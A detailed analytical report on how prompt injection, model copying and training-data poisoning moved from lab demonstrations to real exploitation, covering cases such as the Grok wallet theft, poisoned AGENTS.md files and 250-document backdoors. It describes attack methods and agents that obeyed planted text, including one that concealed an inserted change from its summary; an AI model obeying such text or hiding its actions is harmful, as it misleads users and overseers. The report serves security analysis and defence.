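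A bank transfer can meet all of them. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent €0.02 to a customer's account with an instruction in the description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. The sender needed no access to the customer's phone. This was a demonstration against a deployed product (stage 2), and the bank used it to fix the assistant.

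The requirements can be written as a product. Let *n* be the number of agents that read the planted text, *a* the share of them that can reach something valuable and act on it, *o* the share of those that obey, and *V* the attacker's gain from each success. The attacker can then expect to take

*n* × *a* × *o* × *V*.

If any of the four factors is zero, the total is zero. For a chatbot that could only reply to the person typing, *a* was close to zero, so even a perfect injection earned the attacker almost nothing.

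Defenders can also work on *a* instead of *o*. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which makes stolen data harder to send out by limiting the network requests ChatGPT can make, though the model can still obey an injection. Anthropic had also restricted which web addresses its assistant Claude could open, but in July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it followed. Anthropic has since closed that route.

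### Dating the five stages

| Stage | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shown in a laboratory | September 2022 | Users show that GPT-3 obeys instructions in the text it is processing |
| 2. Shown against a deployed product | February 2023 | Researchers steer Bing Chat with text on a web page |
| 3. Attempted by a real attacker | July 2025 at the latest | Scientists hide text in papers to win over AI reviewers |
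| 4. Succeeded with harm | February 2026 | Someone releases an unauthorised version of Cline |
| 5. Used routinely by many attackers | Not reached for theft by December 2026 | Website owners do plant text routinely to promote themselves |

The dates from stage 2 onward are for indirect injection. Direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, was used in the real world much sooner. Willison named the attack on 12 September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Within days, Twitter users were using the same technique to make a bot that promoted remote work post absurd claims.

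*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) described indirect injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat. Office assistants then gave the attack access to company files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a "zero-click" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that made the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak belongs at stage 2 regardless of its severity.

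The first known real-world attempts were petty. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* lists the cases reported before its own work, including job applicants who hid "hire me" text in their CVs, website owners who told AI systems to leave their content alone, and the scientists who hid prompts in their papers to get favorable reviews. Under a broad definition of exploitation, these people count as attackers. A forecaster who counts only criminals would date stage 3 to December 2025, when Unit 42 reported a fraudulent advertisement containing hidden text aimed at AI ad reviewers.

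According to Willison, anyone who controlled Cline's bug-sorting bot could reach the company's publishing credentials through stored files that the bot shared with the process for releasing new versions. The bot had no direct access to the credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately, then published it on 9 February 2026 after Cline failed to act. The unauthorised release followed eight days later.

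The theft of 4 May 2026 involved two AI systems on the social network X: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, which moves cryptocurrency when users tell it to. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which the wallet needed to make a transfer that large, and then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and posted the result publicly, and Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains.

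The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that the attacker took about $175,000 and returned 80% after being identified. That would leave a net loss of about $35,000, so the answer to a forecasting question about "losses over $100,000" would depend on whether it meant gross or net losses.

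A few weeks later, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison doubts that this was prompt injection, and he is right, because the hackers made an ordinary request through the channel meant for requests, and Meta had given the bot the power to grant it.

The lag from stage 1 to stage 4 was thus 41 months, or 36 months counting from the indirect attack on Bing Chat. That is the lag for prompt injection as a class of attack. An attacker exploited the specific flaw at Cline eight days after it was published. Once attackers had a particular product to target, a published way into it and something worth taking, they exploited prompt injection about as quickly as ordinary software flaws.

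*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides a full attack into seven steps, from getting text into the model's input, through gaining a lasting foothold, to reaching the final goal. Of 36 studies and incidents involving production systems, at least 21 covered four or more of the steps, which shows that injection can begin an attack resembling a malware infection. The 36 are a selection of prominent cases that mixes researchers' demonstrations with real incidents, so they do not provide a base rate.

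### What the scans of the web found

Several teams searched for planted injections in early 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. The team first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

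The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a simple search matches those quotations as well as real attacks. Unit 42's article opens with a warning to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a scanner that counted every instruction addressed to an AI would report that warning as an attack.

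Most of the real injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to keep AI systems away, or self-promotion. One prankster hid text telling assistants to change their tone. Some of the promotional text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data. A few pages carried commands to delete a visitor's files, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

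Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months, a rate that would triple them in a year if it continued. Google gives no counts, however, and a rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 500 to 660. It also does not say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots, which varies by up to half. The archive leaves out most social media and everything private, and no scan of public pages could have found a malicious email or the instruction in Bunq's test.

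Unit 42 used data from Palo Alto Networks' security products to document 22 techniques for hiding or wording an injection. The page with the fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to get the same message to an AI reviewer. The repetition suggests that the scammer did not know which attempt would work. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were "actively" weaponising prompt injection, but wrote that it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system.

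Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, because it can seldom see the outcome. It rates a line of hidden text telling an AI to delete its database as "critical". Google classified similar text mostly as experiments and pranks. Both classifications are defensible, but a software flaw is rated critical only if exploiting it would do serious damage. Anyone who compares the two "critical" ratings will therefore greatly overestimate the danger of the injections.

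The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. According to OffSeq's summary of the report, Forcepoint verified ten injections on live websites, some of them aimed at financial fraud. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports, and another seemed designed to find out which AI systems were vulnerable. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint noticed the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. It could also mean that people copy examples from one another.

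### A planted page is not a theft

The payment scam Zscaler described shows how an attempt can turn into a reported success. The scammers pushed fake software documentation up the search results and hid text in it telling coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to rank it first.

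Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments, removed all spending limits, and ran it in a closed environment with 26 models, four of which paid. On the fake DeBank site, two models wrongly judged the page legitimate in some versions of the test, but no model did when it could compare the page with the real site. Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", although no real money was at risk and few companies would give an agent an unlimited budget.

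The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent obeyed, because the site offered the same fake key to human visitors. Yet the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns caused financial losses. A forecasting question that relied on this entry would resolve as a stage 4 success, although the evidence shows only a stage 3 attempt.

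Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the scammers asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. But such small payments require many victims. Suppose 1% of the agents that read the page can pay without approval, and 4 in 26 of those obey and pay $3 each. A thousand agents reading the page would then bring in 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.154 × $3, or about $4.60. The scammers would need more than 30,000 agents to visit each month to earn $150 a month.

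Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found subscriptions to prompt injection tools on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. Sellers offered tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported the findings on 30 July. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because they can appear in a victim's calendar without being accepted, and an AI assistant may then read them when it summarises the day.

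An advertisement on a criminal forum proves only that somebody hopes to sell a tool. Proofpoint questioned whether agents would process one of the PDF examples as intended, and it had not seen attackers use hidden email instructions regularly or on a large scale. Still, a market lowers the cost for later attackers, as the $4,000 kit did in the phishing example.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a more lucrative attempt, which Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as the heads of the target companies and emailed financial controllers invoices for about $88,000, with a discount that would soon expire. Each email also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that read it. A single payment would cover a $150 monthly subscription for almost 49 years, so the criminals could profit even if very few emails succeeded.

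The fraudsters also risked little by adding the instruction. Their scam was a familiar one that works on people, and the hidden text could help it succeed if an AI agent handled the mail instead. Prompt injection may well spread this way, as an easy addition to existing scams. Such attacks would be hard to count, because a company that paid the invoice might never learn whether the email had deceived its financial controller or its software.

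### Poisoned files for coding agents

Coding agents meet all the requirements for harm. They read files that strangers wrote, run commands and often have access to passwords or publishing credentials. Developers use a file named AGENTS.md to explain how a project works, and many agents look for it in the folder where they start and follow it as standing instructions. An attacker who can place such a file does not have to disguise a command as data, because the agent is supposed to obey the file.

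In a laboratory demonstration by the chip company NVIDIA, a compromised software library wrote a malicious AGENTS.md file. OpenAI's agent Codex then added a five-minute delay to a program and left the change out of its summary. NVIDIA described the demonstration in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, dates to 20 April 2026.

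Six months later, on 22 October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it had an instruction for the agent to install a package containing malware. The agent tried to install the package, but Forever's monitoring software blocked it. The case belongs at the very end of stage 3 because the injection worked on the model but was stopped by the system around it.

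Forever presents the case as proof that a website can plant such a file on a visitor's machine. Its researchers showed that this is possible, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that they could not determine how the customer's file got there. Either way, many users could be exposed. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Forever's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, but it also published the name of the malicious package, which others could check.

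More cases followed within days. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) cites a report by the security company JFrog that attackers had put malicious AGENTS.md files in 42 code repositories. This looks like the beginning of wider use, although one person could have poisoned all 42, and a poisoned repository does nothing until somebody's agent opens it.

Some attacks on coding agents do not involve prompt injection. Forkast reported that the Miasma worm, a self-spreading program first seen in June 2026, planted files aimed at four coding agents. Tenable explains that this worm and a related one change an agent's settings so that the agent runs a malicious command at the start of every session. The software runs the command automatically, regardless of the model's output. A better model would not prevent these attacks, so they belong with conventional attacks on software.

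Malicious "skills" are harder to classify. A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user adds to an agent such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills on one marketplace found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. But 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign, without which the share would have been 0.2%. Levi found nine malicious skills with about 6,880 downloads on the same marketplace, and considers them an attack through the text that agents read. Since the user chooses to install a skill, a malicious one resembles a traditional Trojan horse at least as much as a prompt injection.

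Researchers' demonstrations still greatly outnumber real-world attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that in June, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that a harmless-looking repository could lead Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to give an outsider access to a developer's machine.

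Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a demonstration that reached real companies. Researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large technology firms, defence contractors and other big companies. Many of the sites publish text files to help AI systems use the companies' products. On 120 sites, these files pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and put up packages that only reported back to them. The first report arrived within an hour. The agents were following the companies' own documentation, which contained no malicious instructions, but a criminal could have registered the same names.

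### Why the harm came in 2026

Writing a prompt injection takes no special skill, so the effort of preparing one cannot explain a lag of more than three years. Google's explanation is that AI systems used to be poor targets because they had little worth stealing and often failed to carry out the malicious action even when an injection worked. Agents have since become more capable and gained access to accounts, money and code.

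The confirmed cases fit this explanation well. Cline's bot could run commands and reach publishing credentials, and Bankrbot could move money. Use of such agents also grew quickly just before the attacks. In early 2026, OpenClaw was two months old and already had more than 114,000 GitHub stars, a mark of users' approval. But explanations devised after the event usually fit, and this one does not easily account for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could read company emails and files well before 2026, and EchoLeak showed a way to extract them, yet no criminal is known to have used that method.

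Access to something valuable is therefore not enough to attract attackers. A criminal who steals company documents still has to turn them into money, and phishing the employees may be easier. Proofpoint suspects that attackers have not changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well, which is how a work-averse attacker would behave. Cryptocurrency is different because a stolen token is already money, and publishing credentials are nearly as useful because they give access to thousands of machines at once. The timing makes most sense if attackers waited until agents had access to something they could easily turn into money, not just to data.

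A rival explanation is that defences held the attackers back. The test results vary enormously.

| Test | Target | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Three Claude models in Claude Code's "auto mode" | 720 | None succeeded |
| Public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval | An OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 | 6,000 emails | None succeeded |
| Zscaler | One test agent with 26 models | One payment scam | 4 models paid |
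| IssueTrojanBench | Coding agents reading bug reports | 696 variants | 79% succeeded |
| Forever Security | Codex reading a planted file | Repeated trials | Over 90% succeeded |

In auto mode, a second model checks each action before Claude Code carries it out. If the 720 attempts had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, up to about 4% of scenarios could succeed. Irarrázaval's challenge gives an upper limit of 0.05% for attempts like those people sent him, and a criminal who sent a million such emails could still succeed up to 500 times. Both tests provide little evidence about a skilled attacker who keeps adapting.

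*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the benchmark with the 79% success rate, which researchers at Concordia University built from six bug reports in two real projects. Johann Rehberger, a prompt injection specialist, reported in August 2026 that one of his attacks beat auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison acknowledges that this was not a classic injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. Instead, it ran a harmless-looking program in a folder that the attacker had prepared. Even an excellent defence against planted instructions can fail to stop this kind of attack.

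Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through a session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. The best defences have improved, and they probably prevent many thefts now. But they cannot explain why, between 2022 and 2025, hardly anyone tried to profit from fooling models, even though it was easier then. If defences had been the main obstacle, attacks should have declined as defences improved, but attempts rose in 2026.

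Poor detection is harder to rule out. Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all published within about four months of one another, and attacks can seem new when people have only just started looking for them. An assistant that leaks a file through its normal functions may leave no sign of a break-in, so some data thefts before 2026 could have escaped notice. Large thefts of money are less likely to have gone unnoticed, because the owner eventually sees that the money is gone. Newly started searches also cannot explain the 32% rise Google found, because Google ran the same search on different snapshots.

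Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so the same search could be run on pages from 2023 and 2024. If malicious injections were nearly as common then, the apparent wave of 2026 would be partly due to increased attention. If they were almost absent, slow detection would explain little of the delay, at least on the public web. There is no such archive of emails and private repositories, where the most valuable targets are.

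## Copying models and poisoning training data

Language models are also trained on text from Common Crawl's snapshots, so text planted on a web page can end up in a model's training data. Planting text to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. In model copying, the attacker collects a finished model's answers and trains an imitation on them. Researchers showed years ago that both attacks could be cheap. By December 2026, companies were copying their rivals' models on a huge scale, according to those rivals, but there was no confirmed case of poisoned web data harming a major language model.

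### Copying a model by asking it questions

A model's answers reveal something about its parameters. The simplest case is logistic regression, which turns the features of an input, *x*, into a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*x* + *β*))).

The owner keeps the weights *w* and the constant *β* secret. But an attacker can rearrange the formula as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*, so every answer that includes *p* gives them one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 random queries are normally enough to find them all.

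Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on Amazon's paid prediction service in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They also copied decision trees on a rival service, BigML. A tree has no equation to solve, so they used its confidence scores to identify which branch each input had followed and map the tree.

| Service | Model and data | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
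| Amazon | Logistic regression, digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, "Adult" data set | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree, German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

Each copy agreed with the original on every input the team tested. BigML's customers could charge others $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 predictions, so the largest of these attacks would have cost about $20 at most. The team had trained the target models in its own accounts, so this was a demonstration against a deployed product (stage 2) with no victim. Hiding the confidence scores made copying up to 100 times slower but did not prevent it.

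Copying a language model is much less exact, because nobody can solve for billions of parameters this way. Instead, the copier asks a strong "teacher" model questions and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. The student learns only selected skills. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model.

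### Sixteen million exchanges

In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood dated the first highly publicised distillation attack to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. American companies began to give details a year later. In February 2026, OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a memo reported by The News.

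Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests meant to copy Claude with those of other customers.

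The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gained. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, but its 150,000 were 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers in some requests, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they have collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

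The public version of the advisory gives weak support for that last claim. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic had reported from its own records, but they are a reason to check the details.

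### Whether copying is an attack

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The three agencies call it legitimate and useful, and Anthropic says leading AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

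The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that these companies' fast progress depends in significant part on copying and therefore doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. Outsiders cannot check the request records Anthropic used to attribute the copying to these companies.

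The American companies object to how their rivals got the answers and what they did with them. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. Large-scale copying through false accounts therefore counts as exploitation in the wild. A university team that pays for 5,000 answers and publishes its method is a much weaker case, even if it breaks the same terms. Forecasters should therefore ask about something observable, such as whether a provider will report that a named company used more than 1,000 fraudulent accounts. The question "Will a company distill a rival's model?" is too broad because it would include much ordinary research.

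The harm is even harder to establish than the lack of permission. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

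### How altered data plants a behaviour

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. If gibberish follows an odd phrase every time the phrase appears, the model learns to produce gibberish after it. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

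For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker might do it. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve a different image. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. The team bought some expired domains listed in ten datasets and recorded more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but served no images.

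In a separate experiment on its own copy of the data, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, limiting itself to domains costing up to $1,000. The resulting model misclassified the chosen picture 60% of the time. The $60 would have bought control of about 40 times as many images, though probably not ones with suitable captions.

A second method exploits the known schedule on which Wikipedia archives snapshots of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when the archiving program will reach an article can alter it just beforehand. The false text then stays in the snapshot even after an editor corrects the live page.

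Researchers still expected large language models to be hard to poison, because they assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. One hundred such documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

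For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study assumed, that would have taken 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many. The number of documents needed may stay constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the association. But in a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone. Making a model produce gibberish is also of little use to most criminals. Souly and colleagues planted a more useful backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, but they did so by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which companies usually prepare themselves or buy from contractors.

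### How much data an attacker can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people in industry, found that studies of poisoning assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. If outsiders can access only 1% of a company's data, most published attacks won't work. The survey also found that research on model stealing assumes attackers can make more queries than companies usually allow.

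Neither finding fits chatbots well, because their makers sell queries by the million and train on web pages that strangers can edit. The survey was aimed at people who build or manage models themselves, and it was not sent to anyone who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The survey is still a good guide to a bank's fraud detector, which few outsiders could copy or poison.

For the open web, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated an attacker's reach by following comments from web pages into training data. They simulated the comments so as not to deface real sites. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the final dataset is

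P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013), which a commenting program could manage. The real number is probably higher, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are as effective as 250 long documents. Text in automated advertisements did not get through at all, because the crawler's copy of a page leaves it out.

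Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The models learned the preference, but later training as assistants removed much of it. About 40% of the effect survived in the smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so changing a model's opinions through poisoning may be harder than planting a rare trigger.

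### Who has tried to poison a model

The best-known suspects in the poisoning of training data are the operators of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this purpose almost certain. Its audit found Pravda articles in Common Crawl and further signs that language models had absorbed them.

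It is much less clear whether the campaign works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. A later study asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (UTS, 2025). The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it already knew the network had spread.

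Neither figure measures poisoned training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so one that cites a Pravda page may have just found it online. To show that training was responsible, a tester would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the articles. Even the articles in Common Crawl may not have reached a model's training data. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, filters discarded about 94% of the pages from which a comment had been extracted. Pravda therefore belongs at stage 3, an attempt by a real attacker.

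A case from August 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse poisoned search results with poisoned training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that members of r/poison, a forum with 46,000 followers, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary was wrong because of the pages the search had retrieved. There is no evidence that the claim had entered any model's training data, and a better search ranking would have removed it without retraining.

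Other poisoners state their purpose openly. Poison Fountain, which Futurism covered at its launch in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to code containing what SC Media describes as subtle logic errors. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a paper on poisoning published in October 2025 inspired the organisers, so only about three months passed between the research and an attempt to use it. There is no public evidence that the faulty code has damaged a model.

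Artists have tools for the same purpose. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns, for example, to draw a cat when asked for a dog. Artists are free to alter their own pictures, and companies often collect those pictures without permission. Calling the use of Nightshade exploitation is at least as debatable as calling distillation an attack, so people who write forecasting questions should specify whether it counts.

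An attacker who tampers with a finished model doesn't need to get text into somebody else's dataset. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, retrain and share again. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned one of these open models in about an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets or altered models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Both are demonstrations, but security firms have also found real malicious files on model-sharing sites. These are usually ordinary malware, which works because some file formats let a model file run commands as soon as a program opens it. The model inside may be sound, so such cases belong with conventional software attacks.

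### Why copying spread and poisoning did not

| Stage | Model copying | Poisoning of web training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shown in a laboratory | By 2016 | By 2023 |
| 2. Shown against a deployed product | 2016, on Amazon and BigML | No clear case; researchers came close in 2023 but altered nothing |
| 3. Attempted by a real attacker | Late 2024 at the latest | 2024 (Pravda, probably) or January 2026 (Poison Fountain) |
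| 4. Succeeded with harm | Early 2025 at the earliest, disputed | No confirmed case by December 2026 |
| 5. Used routinely by many attackers | By early 2026, if copying counts as an attack | Not reached |

The lag from stage 2 to stage 3 was about eight years for copying. Google's complaint about Bing in 2011 would put the first attempt before the demonstration, but Microsoft denied the accusation. The lag is weak evidence of how hard copying was, because the targets in 2016 were models that scored loans or recognised digits, and few competitors wanted them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the campaigns that the US agencies describe began about two years later. For poisoning, the lag from the 2023 paper to a first attempt was perhaps a year, but there is no known case of poisoners getting further.

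Payoff explains part of this. At a hypothetical price of two cents per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost $260,000. DeepSeek has quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for one model, which the US agencies consider misleadingly low. In the attacker's inequality, copying has a large *V*, a modest *C* and hardly any punishment, since the usual penalty is a closed account that a reseller can replace. A poisoner gets a model that produces gibberish on command or slightly favors one aircraft maker, and neither is easy to sell.

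Copiers also learn much faster than poisoners. They can read each answer as it arrives, discard the bad ones and change their questions the same day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Someone who plants text on the web has to wait months for a company to collect it, filter it, train a model and release it. If the text has no visible effect, the poisoner can't tell whether a filter removed it, later training erased its effect or there was too little of it. People who want to influence chatbots can poison search results instead and see within minutes whether it worked. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay in 2016 could also see its replies at once.

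The third difference is that outsiders can detect copying more easily than poisoning, which makes the comparison less certain. Copying leaves accounts, payments and request records with a company that has good reason to complain. A well-made backdoor leaves nothing to notice until somebody uses the trigger, and a company that found one might not announce it. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks of the kind they had invented. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. But they searched two image datasets for one method, using data from 2022 or earlier. An intelligence service could have planted a backdoor in a language model since then undetected. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of criminal cases, because criminals usually have to use a backdoor to profit from it.

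*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data tested only what chatbots write, and examines whether such poison can make an agent take a harmful action after all its later training. A backdoor in an agent that handles passwords would be worth far more to an attacker than one that produces gibberish. An attacker who tampers with an open model also doesn't have to wait for someone to train on poisoned text, and can test the backdoor before sharing the file. The first confirmed theft through a poisoned language model is therefore more likely to involve an altered model that somebody downloaded than text planted on the web.

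Copiers may lose some of their fast feedback. The US agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which in effect poisons the copier's training data. The companies are well placed to do this because the copier gets its data from them, and they can query the finished copy to check whether the poisoning worked. But they may mistake an honest customer for a copier, and that customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

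## AI agents that break into computer systems

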